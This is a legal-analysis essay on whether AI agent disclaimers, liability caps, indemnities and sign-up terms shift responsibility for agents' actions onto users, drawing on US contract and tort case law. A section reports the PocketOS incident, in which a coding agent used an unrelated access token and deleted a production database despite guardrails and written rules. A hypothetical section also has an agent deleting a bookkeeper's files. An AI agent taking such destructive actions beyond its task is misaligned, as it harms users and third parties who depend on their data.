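# Do Disclaimers Shift Responsibility for AI Agents' Actions onto Users?

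## What agent disclaimers say and how they could move liability

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running commands, sending messages or buying things. Companies that sell agents usually attach disclaimers, which are statements meant to reduce their responsibility for what the agent does. Some disclaimers are in the terms that a customer accepts when opening an account. Others appear on the screen while the agent works, often as a reminder that it makes mistakes and that somebody should check its work. Software companies have used such language for decades, mostly for programs that did little without a person's input. An agent may run for hours with nobody watching, and it can mistakenly delete a database or pay the wrong account.

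Several parties might bear the loss when an agent causes harm. The *provider* is the company that makes the agent or offers it to others. The *user* gives the agent its task and has accepted the provider's terms. A *deployer* is a business that uses an agent in its own operations or in front of its customers, such as an airline with a booking agent on its website. One company can be both a user and a deployer. For example, a software firm whose engineers work with a coding agent is a user to the agent's provider and a deployer to its own customers. Outsiders, such as a user's client, can also lose data or money without having accepted any terms.

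In the United States, an injured person would normally turn to contract law, negligence or product liability. Under contract law, a customer who did not get what the seller promised can claim enough money to put her in the position she would have been in had the promise been kept, but the two sides may agree beforehand to narrow that claim. Negligence requires no agreement. A person or company that fails to take reasonable care owes damages to people it could foresee harming, provided they can prove the carelessness and the resulting loss. Product liability makes a seller liable for injury or property damage caused by a defective product, in many cases without proof of carelessness. The defect may be in the design, in how a particular item was made, or in a missing or inadequate warning. Whether an AI agent counts as a product in this sense is disputed.

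### Five kinds of disclaimer

Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), the agreement for individual users of its Claude models, are a convenient example because they contain all the common kinds of disclaimer.

A warranty is a promise that goods or services will meet some standard, and a *warranty disclaimer* withdraws that promise. Sales law includes a few warranties in a deal even when the seller never mentions them, such as that goods are fit for their ordinary purpose. Anthropic disclaims these and offers its services and the agent's actions "as is", with no warranty of accuracy, reliability or security, among other things. A customer who complains that the agent wasn't good enough therefore has no warranty to rely on.

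A *liability cap* allows a claim but limits how much the user can recover. Anthropic's terms exclude all damages, including direct damages. If a court rejected that exclusion, the terms would still cap damages at the greater of $100 and what the user paid in the six months before the loss. According to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, OpenAI caps its liability at the greater of $100 and twelve months' fees.

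Under an *indemnity*, the user promises to pay when someone else makes a claim against the provider. Anthropic's indemnity covers losses and lawyers' fees that relate to the user's use of the service or to the agent's actions, and it has no cap.

Agents have made the *responsibility clause* ("you are responsible for what the agent does") more prominent. Anthropic makes the user responsible for everything she types in and for "all Actions", which it defines to include software manipulation and system interactions. Of the five clauses, this one has the vaguest legal effect. It might mean that the user cannot complain to Anthropic when an action goes wrong, that she must answer to outsiders whom the action harms, or both. The wording does not settle which, and lawyers on either side could base an argument on it.

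The last of the five, the *review instruction*, tells the user to check the agent's work before it takes effect. Under Anthropic's terms, the user accepts that actions "may not be error free or operate as you intended" and agrees to confirm them independently before relying on them. On screen, the instruction often appears as a permission prompt, which asks the user to approve the agent's next command. Only the review instruction could prevent an accident, because the other four only allocate its cost.

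Anthropic applies its warranty disclaimer and liability cap only as far as the law permits, and it tells users that some jurisdictions do not allow parts of these terms. Its drafters evidently did not expect every part to be enforceable everywhere.

### How widely companies use them

*Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compares 14 policy documents that govern nine AI coding tools, as they appeared online on February 12, 2026. Treude started from an earlier catalogue of 90 coding assistants, checked it against industry surveys, and kept the tools with publicly available terms. Two researchers read the documents independently, sorted the clauses under ownership, responsibility and liability, data, and delegated use, and discussed unclear cases until they agreed.

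The nine companies set similar terms. The customer gets rights in what the tool produces and, in return, takes responsibility for whether it is correct and lawful. OpenAI assigns the output to users, who "must evaluate Output for accuracy and appropriateness". GitHub requires users of its Copilot assistant to make sure that suggestions don't break the law or infringe anyone's rights. Replit, a platform for building apps, warns that code from its AI "may be erroneous or incomplete" and accepts no responsibility for accuracy.

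The companies' indemnity terms differ. Replit asks customers to cover any loss it suffers from their use of the platform. Anysphere, the company behind the code editor Cursor, asks them to cover claims that arise from unauthorized use, from violations of law or of other people's rights, or from content they submitted. If an agent wiped a stranger's files while its user was doing nothing forbidden, Replit's wording would plainly apply. Anysphere's might apply if the deletion violated the stranger's rights, but the customer would have grounds to contest it.

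OpenAI takes on some liability by promising to cover some business customers if somebody claims that the output infringes intellectual property. It withdraws that cover if the customer "disabled, ignored, or did not use" the relevant safety features. The promise would not help after a deletion, which is not an intellectual property claim, but it is an interesting model because the customer keeps her protection by using the safeguards, and the company pays if they were not enough.

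Treude's sample is modest, and the study expressly avoids legal interpretation. It is good evidence of what companies write, but it doesn't show what courts will enforce. Its main criticism is that the terms treat whatever the agent does as an extension of what the user intended, as if delegating a job were the same as using a tool. Treude thinks this allocation of responsibility is coherent when a programmer closely supervises an assistant, but doubtful once the tool plans and carries out many steps by itself.

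*Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, March 2026) reports similar findings for general consumer services. The study examined 21 documents that apply to ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini and Le Chat, as presented to consumers in the European Union in November 2025. Two annotators per service used the documents to answer 59 questions. In 57 cases only one of the pair recorded an answer, and in another 29 their answers differed, so a colleague with experience of legal terms had to adjudicate. The annotators had practised on such documents beforehand, so ordinary customers would probably find them at least as hard to interpret.

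All six companies disclaimed warranties, and none assured users that outputs would be accurate. All six made the user solely responsible for ensuring that outputs met the rules, and liable for those outputs, particularly toward third parties. Paying customers got no better terms than free users. Pandit and colleagues object that users cannot do what the terms require. An output depends on the model, hidden instructions that the company adds, and the user's prompt, and the user controls only the prompt.

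The companies have a case for holding users responsible, because the user picks the task, knows which files matter and can back them up. The provider usually cannot tell a folder of holiday photos from the only copy of a business's accounts. Agents strengthen this case because the user also decides what access to grant. But they also strengthen the objection of Pandit and colleagues, because a user can read a wrong answer and discard it, whereas a deletion has already happened by the time the user sees it.

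### From answers to actions

Most of the disclaimer language in both studies covers outputs, meaning text and code that a person might check before using. In 2026, some companies extended this language to agents' actions.

The clearest example is the section on "Dots and Agentic Features" in the November 13 version of OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026). Dots are personal agents that OpenAI launched in late September, so this text is newer than anything Treude read. OpenAI makes users "responsible for actions they take and content they share", and separately responsible for oversight that suits the task and its possible consequences. It defines oversight to include setting clear instructions and limits and reviewing what the agent does and sends. For purchases, users must give guidance, watch their accounts and report errors promptly to the bank or payment company. The section is three short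 paragraphs without all-caps text or legal Latin, and it is much easier to understand than the older clauses.

The social network X made a similar change. Its January 2026 terms, as preserved by ConductAtlas, made users responsible for their use of the service and for content, including prompts and outputs. In *Updates to our Terms of Service* (2026), X announced that from October 9 its terms would "better reflect" users' responsibility for "features that perform autonomous actions on your behalf". X presents this as a clarification, but a customer might reasonably see it as an added responsibility, since answering for what a program does is a greater burden than answering for what it writes.

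The same companies sell agents by stressing how little attention they need. Less than three weeks after the November terms, OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* presented dots as proactive assistants that "take on ongoing responsibilities" and find ways to help "before you ask". In April, OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) had promised teams shared agents that "keep working even when you're not" and invited them to run the agents on a schedule.

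The advertising and the terms do not flatly contradict each other. In one of OpenAI's examples, a dot notices a price drop on a television and starts a refund request once the user approves. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, also reported that dots ask for approval before sensitive actions. But OpenAI also holds the user responsible for actions she did not approve, including whatever a dot with its own cloud computer and access to some of more than 4,000 apps does while she is asleep. OpenAI does not say whether "reviewing actions" means reviewing them before or after they happen. The user can review a calendar entry the next morning, but by then it would be too late to review an email to a customer or a deletion.

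### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On April 24, 2026 (the date in the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* entry), a coding agent deleted the company's production database, the live one those firms depended on. The founder, Crane, published his account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the next day. Crane wrote that the agent was Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model.

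The agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a test copy of the system, when a login credential did not match. It looked for an access token, a string of characters that lets a program act on an account, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains, but it gave access to everything PocketOS had at Railway, the company that hosted the database. The agent used it to send Railway a single command to delete a storage volume. Nine seconds later the database was gone, and as far as PocketOS could see, so were the backups on the same volume.

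Most of the missing checks Crane lists concern Railway. Its interface for programs did not require anyone to type "DELETE", did not warn that the volume held live data, and did not confine the command to the test environment. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, largely agreed. He explained that the command ran at once and could not be undone, while a person who deleted the same volume through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to reverse it. But he disputed Crane's complaint that Railway offered no way to restrict a token. He replied that narrower tokens existed, though he conceded that the screen for creating them did not make the choice obvious.

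Cursor's documentation, which Crane quotes, describes "Destructive Guardrails" that can stop commands from damaging production systems, and PocketOS had added written rules of its own, but neither stopped the command. Much of the press interest went to what Crane calls the agent's confession, a passage in which it listed the rules it had broken and stated that it had guessed. That passage is weak evidence of why the deletion happened, because a language model asked to explain a disaster will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is correct. The token and the command are better evidence, and both companies describe them the same way.

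Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reported that Railway restored the data from separate disaster backups within 30 minutes of its chief executive contacting Crane, and that the disruption lasted about 30 hours. During the disruption, rental firms had customers at the counter on a Saturday morning and no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway has since given its programming interface the same 48-hour delay as its website.

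An instruction to review the agent's actions would have been of little use here, since Crane describes no moment when a person saw the command before it ran. He also does not mention which approval settings PocketOS had chosen in Cursor. A court dividing the blame would ask about that early on, because a company that switches off approval prompts is in a weaker position than one that never received any. The indemnity and the cap raise a different problem, because PocketOS had accepted Cursor's and Railway's terms, but the rental firms, which bore much of the harm, had a contract with PocketOS and not with the agent's makers.

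### A bookkeeper's losses

PocketOS was a software company with engineers, and its founder's post drew millions of views. An invented case with a more ordinary user makes the sums easier to follow.

A self-employed bookkeeper pays $20 a month for an agent that its provider advertises as working unattended. When she opened her account, she accepted terms with a liability cap and an indemnity like Anthropic's. The screen shows a notice to review commands before running them. After six months, while sorting files on her computer, the agent permanently deletes her family photographs, her business ledgers and a client's records. Rebuilding the ledgers will cost her $12,000, and the loss of the records costs the client $30,000.

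The cap is the greater of $100 and the fees she paid in the last six months, which come to 6 × $20 = $120. That $120 covers all her claims combined, including the photographs, the ledgers and anything she has to pay her client. She would therefore bear $41,880 of her $42,000 in money losses, about 99.7 percent, not counting the value of the photographs. OpenAI's twelve-month period would give the same cap, since she has paid for only six months. If she had paid ten times the price, the cap would still be only $1,200.

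She can recover at most $120, and only if she proves a claim and overcomes the clause that excludes damages altogether.

She could end up bearing the client's $30,000 loss in two ways. The client may sue her directly, because she held the records and lost them. She could then recover no more than the same $120 from the provider. Or the client, who never accepted the provider's terms, may sue the provider and win. The indemnity would then let the provider recover that money from her, plus its lawyers' fees. So if every clause holds, a customer who pays $20 a month in effect insures the company that sold her the agent, with no upper limit.

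### Four ways a disclaimer could work

That calculation assumes that the terms work as a *waiver*, an agreement by the bookkeeper to give up claims she would otherwise have had. This is the provider's most powerful argument, because a cap applies however careless the provider was, unless a court refuses to enforce it. It is also the hardest to establish, because the provider has to show that she agreed, which often depends on the design of the sign-up page, and the court has to be willing to enforce such a one-sided bargain. The waiver binds only her, so it cannot take away the client's own claim.

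If the waiver fails, the notice on the screen may still count as a *warning*. A seller who knows of a danger that users would not notice has a duty to tell them, and a good enough warning answers a claim that the seller failed to do so. Users do not have to agree to the warning for it to have this effect, but its wording matters a great deal. A bookkeeper who reads "Review commands before running them" does not learn that one command can permanently erase files unrelated to her task. Even with a good enough warning, she could still make other complaints, such as arguing that the agent should have been designed to move files to a recoverable folder and wait. The PocketOS case shows that this demand is realistic, since Railway already had a 48-hour delay on its website when the agent bypassed it.

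A disclaimer can also serve as evidence of what the user could reasonably expect. Some claims depend on this, such as a claim that a seller broke a promise about quality or that a product was more dangerous than an ordinary buyer would suppose. A provider who warned that the agent makes mistakes will argue that the bookkeeper got what the disclaimer described. But a court that considers expectations will probably look at the advertising as well, and this provider promised an agent that works unattended. The bookkeeper could not leave it unattended and also read each command before it ran. A judge might decide that the notice qualifies the slogan because it is more specific, or that she subscribed because of the slogan and the notice took back what she had paid for. Companies that advertise their agents as proactive weaken their disclaimers most as evidence of what users could expect.

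Finally, the notice can be evidence that *the user was at fault*. The provider told her to review commands, she did not, and the files are gone. Under comparative fault, the rule in most US states, a jury divides the blame in percentages and the judge reduces the damages to match. If the jury put 40 percent on her, a valid $12,000 claim for the ledgers would shrink to $7,200. In many states she would get nothing if her share went above half. The provider can make this argument even if a court throws out the terms, because it doesn't depend on a contract. In the client's case, too, the provider may ask the jury to put part of the blame for the $30,000 on the bookkeeper.

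How much fault a jury should assign to the user depends on whether a reasonable person in her place would have caught the bad command. If usage data show that people approve nearly every permission prompt, her failure to catch this one looks more like a predictable result of the design than carelessness. The provider would answer that she chose to hand over her only copies of the files.

How much the bookkeeper can recover depends partly on how a court treats the same few words. As part of an enforceable waiver, they help limit her total recovery to $120. As evidence that she was at fault, they might reduce a $12,000 claim by $4,800. If they count only as a warning and her complaint is about the agent's design, they might not reduce her claim at all.

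## When clicking "I agree" makes the terms binding

The $120 limit on the bookkeeper's recovery applies only if the provider can prove she agreed to its terms. State law determines whether a contract exists. The cases below mostly apply California law, which federal appeals courts treat as practically the same as New York's on this point.

To hold a user to its online terms, a company must either show that the user actually knew about them and went ahead, or pass a two-part test. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, set out that test in *Berman v. Freedom Financial Network* (2022). First, the page must give reasonably conspicuous notice of the terms, meaning notice that a court can fairly assume a careful internet user would have seen. Second, the user must do something that plainly signals agreement, such as pressing a button or ticking a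 box. A click counts only if the page makes clear that clicking means agreeing.

Lawyers sort web pages by how they ask for agreement. With *clickwrap*, the user ticks a box or presses a button marked "I agree", and courts routinely enforce the terms. With *browsewrap*, the terms are behind a link, usually at the foot of the page, and the company treats any use of the site as acceptance. Courts rarely enforce browsewrap terms against consumers. A *sign-in wrap* falls between the two. It puts a sentence such as "By continuing, you agree to our Terms" near a button that the user was going to press anyway. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit explains in *Are Your Terms of Use Enforceable?* that companies avoid the stricter forms because they do not want extra steps on their sites. As a result, many disputes depend on the layout of a page.

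### What was on the screen

In *Specht v. Netscape Commc'ns Corp* (2002), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York and two neighboring states, held that people who clicked "Download" to get Netscape's free SmartDownload program had not accepted its license. Visitors would have seen a reference to the license only if they scrolled down to the next screen, and the court held that a reasonably careful person would not have known the license existed.

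The same court enforced Uber's terms in *Meyer v. Uber Technologies, Inc.* (2017). Meyer had signed up on his phone, where the payment screen showed the card fields, a few buttons and, directly below them, the words "By creating an Uber account, you agree to the TERMS OF SERVICE", with the link underlined in bright blue. He could see all of it without scrolling. He was also opening an account for repeated use, and people expect terms to apply to such accounts. The button was marked "Register" and the sentence referred to "creating" an account, but the judges thought the button and the sentence were close enough together for the meaning to be clear.

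Berman's facts were much worse for the company. Its websites promised gift cards and free samples, and the reference to terms was in tiny gray type, with gray links, above a large green "continue" button. Even if a visitor read "I understand and agree to the Terms & Conditions", the page did not tell them that pressing the button meant agreeing. The court noted that one more sentence would have fixed this second problem.

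The Ninth Circuit's *Chabolla v. ClassPass, Inc.* (2025) made the test stricter. ClassPass sells access to gyms, and Chabolla went through three screens that mentioned its terms, each with a blue link. On the first, the notice was beneath a "Sign up with Facebook" button, where a customer signing up by email had little reason to look. The second referred to "signing up", but its only button was marked "Continue". The third put "I agree to the Terms of Use" above a button marked "Redeem now", with nothing to indicate that clicking the button meant agreeing. Two judges found that she had not agreed to the terms, while the third, Judge Bybee, thought she had agreed on all three screens.

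Bybee also warned that small differences between websites would now produce opposite results, and ClassPass soon provided an example. In April 2026 a federal trial judge held that another customer had accepted its terms through similar screens. Goldman (2026), a law professor who follows these cases closely, points out in *Remember When the Ninth Circuit Rejected Classpass' TOS Formation?* that mismatches between notices and buttons could easily have made the company lose again. Goldman also objects that the judge relied on what consumers expect without citing any evidence. That is a fair criticism of the whole line of cases, because judges are guessing what a "reasonably prudent internet user" would expect.

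The strict approach has survived so far. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit rejected the notice of terms on a home-security company's checkout page in *Schlueter-Beckner v. SimpliSafe, Inc* (2026), an unpublished ruling with little weight as precedent. The notice was in small gray type, some distance from the "Place order" button. Just above it, a message about saving the customer's card appeared in larger, darker italics, so the company evidently could have made the notice easier to see.

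AI companies face the same test. Two weeks earlier, a federal judge in San José had ruled on the sign-up page for Grok, xAI's chatbot. A user named Skaggs had sued over privacy, and xAI tried to use its terms to move the case to Texas. According to PPC Land's *xAI loses Texas venue bid as court finds Grok terms too faint*, the page showed four sign-up buttons, a line for people who already had an account, empty space, and a gray sentence about the terms at the very bottom. The judge rejected xAI's request, reasoning that a new customer would stop reading at the line for existing ones. She accepted that a regular user with an account should expect some terms, but that did not make up for the faint notice. Goldman writes in *Grok's TOS Formation Failed* that xAI could easily have fixed the page.

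### Why not reading is no defense

Meyer swore that he had not read Uber's terms, and Uber had no evidence that he had. The Second Circuit held that a user who chooses not to read the terms is still bound by them. The rule comes from paper contracts, where signing binds a person even if she did not read the document. *Specht* recognized an exception for cases where the document does not look like a contract and nobody points out its terms.

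The notice must disclose that terms exist but need not describe them. In *Berman*, the gray sentence mentioned "mandatory arbitration", but the judges found this irrelevant because the visitors had not agreed to any terms. By the same logic, a bookkeeper who presses a properly labeled button accepts the liability cap along with everything else, even if she has never heard of liability caps.

The best reason for the rule is that a company can see what a customer does, but not what she has read. If unread terms did not bind, anyone could escape a contract by testifying that she had not read it, and careful readers would have fewer rights than careless ones. A business with millions of customers also needs to know that the same terms apply to all of them. Defenders of the rule add that nobody has to accept the terms. That argument is weaker for AI agents, because Treude found that nine coding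 tools had similar terms.

Critics reply that the rule relies on an opportunity to read the terms that hardly anyone uses. They add that it removes a reason to write fair terms, because a company loses few customers over a clause they never see. In *Adhesive Terms and Liability for AI Agents*, the law professor Kim calls such fine print private lawmaking that lets companies shift liability for agents to users before courts and legislators have decided who should bear it. She would separate terms that assert a company's property rights from terms that take away rights the user already has. A liability cap seems to belong in the second group. She would also make companies strictly liable for harm to outsiders, meaning liable without proof of carelessness.

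The practical argument is a good reason to hold that a contract exists, but a much weaker reason to enforce every clause in it, however harsh. Courts have separate doctrines for refusing to enforce particular terms.

### Notices in the chat window, terminal or documentation

A line under the chat box such as "This agent can make mistakes. Check its work" does not form a contract, because it does not ask the user to agree to anything. It may still serve as a warning, or as evidence that she was careless. The same goes for a permission prompt in a terminal, the text window in which programmers run commands. A user who presses "Approve" authorizes a command, but under *Berman* she does not also accept a legal term unless the prompt makes clear that pressing the button has that effect.

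Some companies try to form a contract in the chat window. Grok's chat screen displayed the words "By messaging Grok, you agree to our Terms", and in May 2026 Frankfurt Kurnit found a similar sentence at the bottom of ChatGPT's home page. A judge ruled that Grok's notice did not form a contract. PPC Land reports that the box for typing was in the top third of the page and the notice was at the very bottom, with links that were not underlined and were barely lighter than the surrounding text. The judge did not reject the method itself, so a clear notice right beside the box might have worked.

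Documentation can become part of a contract if the accepted terms refer to it. No one disputed that one of the SimpliSafe customers had accepted a later set of terms, which incorporated the rules of the American Arbitration Association. The Ninth Circuit held him to those rules even though finding them would have taken him several steps. A provider whose terms require users to follow its safety guide could make a similar argument. A help page that the terms never mention is at most a warning, and a weak one if the user had no reason to open it.

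### When a chatbot gains the power to act

A second ruling in *Specht* might help the many people who accepted their provider's terms when its product could only answer questions. Most of the plaintiffs had clicked "Yes" to a license for Netscape's browser, which included an arbitration clause. The Second Circuit held that this clause did not cover SmartDownload, a separate program that the browser license did not mention. A user could similarly argue that terms for a chatbot do not cover an agent launched two years later. The provider would answer that its terms cover all its services, including new features. That answer would be stronger if the agent were added as a button in the same app than if the user had to install it separately.

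Providers therefore update their terms, as X did in October 2026 for features that act on a user's behalf. Whether an update binds existing users depends partly on what they first accepted. Bloomberg Law's *Photobucket Can Arbitrate Some Claims in Biometric-Privacy Suit* (2026) reports that a judge held a customer to the photo-storage company's 2024 arbitration terms because the terms in force when she joined gave notice that Photobucket could impose new ones.

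A company can also reserve too much power. Goldman discusses *Trimble v. Entrata* alongside the Grok case. Tenants had ticked a box accepting a rent-payment site's terms, which bound anyone who merely visited the site and let the company change them without notice. In August 2026 the federal appeals court for Maryland and nearby states held that the company's promise to arbitrate was illusory because the company could withdraw it at any time. Goldman considers a clause allowing changes without notice toxic to the whole document, though the court ruled only on arbitration.

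Another dispute is about pop-up notices that announce new terms. Four people are suing xAI over sexualized images that they say Grok made of them. According to KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*, xAI argues that three of them each clicked "Got it" twice on update notices and kept using X. The plaintiffs' lawyers reply that one opened his account in 2009, under terms with no clause about future revisions, and that the company changed its terms again during the lawsuit. Clicking "Got it" shows that a person has seen a message, but not necessarily that she accepts a new contract.

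A provider could avoid most of this uncertainty by asking users to tick "I agree" again when they first switch on the agent. That would also be a good time to explain what the agent can delete.

### How arbitration keeps disclaimers out of court

In nearly all of these cases the company was trying to enforce an arbitration clause, and in the Skaggs case a clause that sent disputes to courts in Texas. So none of the rulings decided whether a liability cap was valid, though a cap should also fail if the user never accepted the terms that contain it.

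Arbitration replaces the judge and jury with a private decision-maker. When a user sues, the company asks the court to enforce the arbitration clause. Under the Federal Arbitration Act, the judge normally decides only whether the parties agreed to arbitrate and whether their agreement covers the dispute. The arbitrator may decide even whether the agreement covers the dispute, as happened with the SimpliSafe customer. The arbitrator then decides whether the cap is enforceable, often confidentially and without setting a precedent, so later users who challenge the same cap might have no published decision to rely on.

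Many arbitration clauses also contain a class-action waiver, which stops users from suing as a group. Suppose a faulty agent costs 10,000 people $300 each. A law firm might well take on their combined $3 million case, but few of them would find it worth hiring a lawyer over $300. Uber's terms let individuals go to small claims court, but such cases rarely produce rulings that help anyone else. In a privacy suit filed against OpenAI in May 2026, the plaintiff estimated that the class had millions of members, with possible damages of $5,000 per violation. Frankfurt Kurnit expects the validity of ChatGPT's terms to determine whether that suit goes ahead as a class action or as a single confidential arbitration.

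Companies defend arbitration as faster and cheaper than a lawsuit, and for the bookkeeper's $12,000 ledger claim it might be. But an arbitration clause doesn't always keep a case out of court. Mealey's *Judge Lifts Arbitration Stay In Family's Chatbot Negligence Suit* (2025) describes a minor's claims against Character.AI, which resumed in a Texas court after an arbitrator found that the clause did not cover them. People who never accepted the terms can usually stay in court too. Specht himself ran a website and had never used SmartDownload, and the court refused to make him arbitrate. The first public ruling on an agent's disclaimers may therefore come in a case brought by someone like the bookkeeper's client.

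### The bookkeeper's sign-up screen

Suppose the bookkeeper entered her email address and card number and pressed "Subscribe". The words "By clicking Subscribe, you agree to our Terms" appeared directly above the button in dark, readable type, with the link underlined in blue. She was starting a monthly subscription, so she had reason to expect terms. A court would very probably hold that the terms bind her, including the $120 cap and the indemnity, even if she never opened the link. The provider's case would be even stronger if she had ticked a box to accept them.

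Small changes to the page could reverse the result. If the sentence were in pale gray beneath a Google sign-in button that she did not use, she could rely on *Chabolla* and the Grok ruling. If it referred to "signing up" and the only button were marked "Next", she could argue that she never signaled agreement. She would still have a contract, because she paid for a service, but the provider's written terms would not be part of it. She could then seek the full $42,000 under ordinary law, if she could prove a claim.

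The bookkeeper might still lose if she testifies that she saw the terms, because the pale gray type would then not help her much. PPC Land notes that users had conceded seeing the terms in two earlier cases that Musk's companies won.

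## Which disclaimers courts refuse to enforce

A judge or arbitrator can refuse to enforce individual clauses even when a customer has accepted the provider's terms. Most of the grounds for refusing come from state law, and they protect customers from some losses much better than from others. For example, a customer has far stronger rights if a machine controlled by an agent breaks their arm than if an agent deletes their ledgers.

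### Unfair bargains

Under the doctrine of unconscionability, a court can refuse to enforce a term that is unfair both in its content and in how the company obtained it. The best-known definition comes from *Williams v. Walker-Thomas Furniture Co.* (1965), which involved a Washington, D.C., store that sold furniture on credit. If a customer missed a payment on her latest purchase, the store could repossess things she had bought from it years earlier. The federal appeals court described unconscionability as a lack of meaningful choice for one party combined with terms that unreasonably favor the other. Most states require both elements to some degree. California applies a sliding scale, so a customer who had almost no choice can defeat a somewhat less harsh term.

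Courts find some lack of choice when a customer must take or leave a standard form, especially where competitors use similar terms, as they do for coding tools. But nearly every consumer contract is a standard form, and courts rarely strike down a clause for that reason alone. The outcome usually depends on how harsh the clause is.

Two California appeals court decisions reached opposite results on whether to enforce a company's disclaimer. In *A & M Produce Co. v. FMC Corp.* (1982), a farming company bought a tomato-sorting machine that could not keep up with the harvest. The seller's form disclaimed warranties and excluded *consequential damages*, losses that follow from a failure, such as a spoiled crop. The court refused to enforce either clause, even though the buyer was a business, because it thought no one could reasonably be assumed to buy a mass-produced machine with no enforceable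 standard of performance. In *Lewis v. YouTube* (2015), YouTube deleted a user's account and later restored her videos without their comments and view counts. The court enforced a clause excluding damages, and she got no money.

A paying customer whose agent destroys her business records can cite *A & M Produce*, where the buyer also bought a product to do a job and it did damage instead. The provider will cite *Lewis*, which also concerned lost data and mass-market online terms. A court may also refuse to enforce one clause and enforce the rest, so a customer can escape the indemnity and still be bound by the liability cap.

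### Carelessness, recklessness and intent

In *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), the California Supreme Court refused to enforce a *release* (here, a waiver of claims for future harm) because it affected the public interest. A University of California hospital had required Hugo Tunkl to sign the release, which covered negligence by its staff, before it would admit him.

The court listed six signs of such a release. The business is of a kind suited to government regulation. Its service is very important to the public, often a practical necessity. It serves anyone who qualifies, and it has much more bargaining power than the customer. It uses a standard form that offers no chance to pay extra for protection against negligence. The customer's person or property comes under its control. A release can be unenforceable without showing all six signs.

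An agent provider fits several of them quite well. It sells to nearly anyone, on a standard form with no option to buy more protection, and its agent controls the customer's files while it works. The argument is weakest on necessity, because California courts have generally enforced releases for gyms and ski slopes, which people can do without, and most people can still sort their own files. It would be stronger for an agent that people depended on to collect a pension or arrange medical care.

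Virginia's courts refuse to enforce advance releases of liability for personal injury caused by negligence, while many other states enforce them if the wording is clear. Neither approach gives much protection to someone who has lost only data.

Courts more widely refuse to enforce disclaimers that cover worse conduct. Barry writes in *AI Terms of Service Hope You Don't Read the Fine Print* that companies on both sides of the Atlantic cannot contract out of liability for gross negligence and fraud. This slightly overstates the law in the United States, where the rule varies by state, but it holds in the two states whose law governs many technology contracts. In *City of Santa Barbara v. Superior Court* (2007), a girl with developmental disabilities had drowned at a city summer camp after her mother signed a release. The California Supreme Court held that such a release generally cannot cover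 gross negligence, which it defined as a lack of even scant care or an extreme departure from ordinary standards.

New York applies its version of the rule to liability caps as well. In *Sommer v. Federal Signal Corp.* (1992), a fire alarm company's dispatcher ignored signals from a Manhattan skyscraper because he had misunderstood a call from the building. The state's highest court held that neither a full release nor a cap at a nominal sum would protect the company if its conduct showed reckless disregard for others' rights. The court left a jury to decide whether the conduct was that reckless.

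The California Supreme Court similarly held in *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025) that a company cannot limit its liability for willful injury, though it may do so for a breach of contract alone. This will seldom help an agent's user, because even a log line stating that the agent is about to break a rule does not prove that anyone at the provider intended the harm.

Gross negligence is more promising, and the evidence would mostly be about what the provider knew. If its engineers had received 200 reports of the agent deleting files outside the task, had a fix ready, and shipped the next version without it, a jury could well call that reckless. If nobody had seen that kind of deletion before, it would probably be ordinary negligence at most. Mark Khater, a Cambridge researcher whom Barry interviewed, also expects lawsuits to focus on what providers knew about their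 systems' limitations and when.

Delta Air Lines is using this route against the security company CrowdStrike, whose faulty update crashed millions of Windows computers in July 2024. Delta puts its losses at more than $500 million, while CrowdStrike's lawyers said the contract capped its liability in the single-digit millions. In May 2025 a Georgia judge allowed Delta's gross negligence claim to proceed, relying on Delta's allegation that testing the update on one computer would have revealed the error. The ruling did not decide whether CrowdStrike was grossly negligent, but it shows how a business customer can get past a cap at the start of a case.

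### Warranties and follow-on losses in sales law

The Uniform Commercial Code is a model law that the states have adopted with some variations. Its Article 2, in force in every state except Louisiana, governs sales of goods, which it defines as movable things. Courts have often treated packaged software as goods. In *Advent Systems v. Unisys* (1991), a federal appeals court did so, comparing a program on a disk to a lecture printed in a book. Software that runs on the seller's servers looks more like a service. When a deal mixes goods and services, courts commonly ask which one predominates. An AI agent may install a small program on the customer's computer, but the model usually runs in the provider's data center, so many courts would probably treat the agent as a service.

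Under section 2-316 of Article 2, a seller who wants to exclude the implied warranty that goods are fit for their ordinary purpose must either mention "merchantability" or use a phrase such as "as is". A written exclusion that mentions merchantability must also be conspicuous, meaning that a reasonable person ought to have noticed it. This is why software terms contain so many paragraphs in capitals. The rule doesn't help buyers much online, since a paragraph in capitals may count as conspicuous even if the buyer never opened the document.

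Explicit promises are harder to disclaim. If a seller states a fact about the product and also disclaims all warranties, section 2-316 requires courts to read the two as consistent where reasonable and otherwise to disregard the disclaimer. "Moves deleted files to a recoverable folder" would be such a promise. "Works while you sleep" might be, although a provider would call it sales talk. The provider might also rely on a clause stating that the written terms are the whole agreement, which can keep earlier advertising out of the case.

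Section 2-719 lets a seller limit the buyer's remedies or exclude consequential damages unless doing so is unconscionable. For consumer goods, excluding damages for bodily injury is presumptively unconscionable, but there is no such presumption for commercial loss. If a limited remedy "fails of its essential purpose", the buyer can use the Code's ordinary remedies. This usually happens when a seller promised repairs but never managed to fix the product. A cap on damages is much less likely to fail in this way.

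*M.A. Mortenson Co. v. Timberline Software Corp.* (2000) closely resembles an agent case. Mortenson, a construction company, used Timberline's program to prepare a bid for work on a Seattle hospital. It submitted the bid despite the program's error messages, and the price was about $1.95 million too low. Timberline already knew about the bug. The Washington Supreme Court applied Article 2, since both parties agreed that it governed, and enforced a license that limited damages to the fee. So a seller's knowledge of a defect does not automatically defeat a cap on damages. A customer who wants to rely on that knowledge does better to plead gross negligence, where state law allows it.

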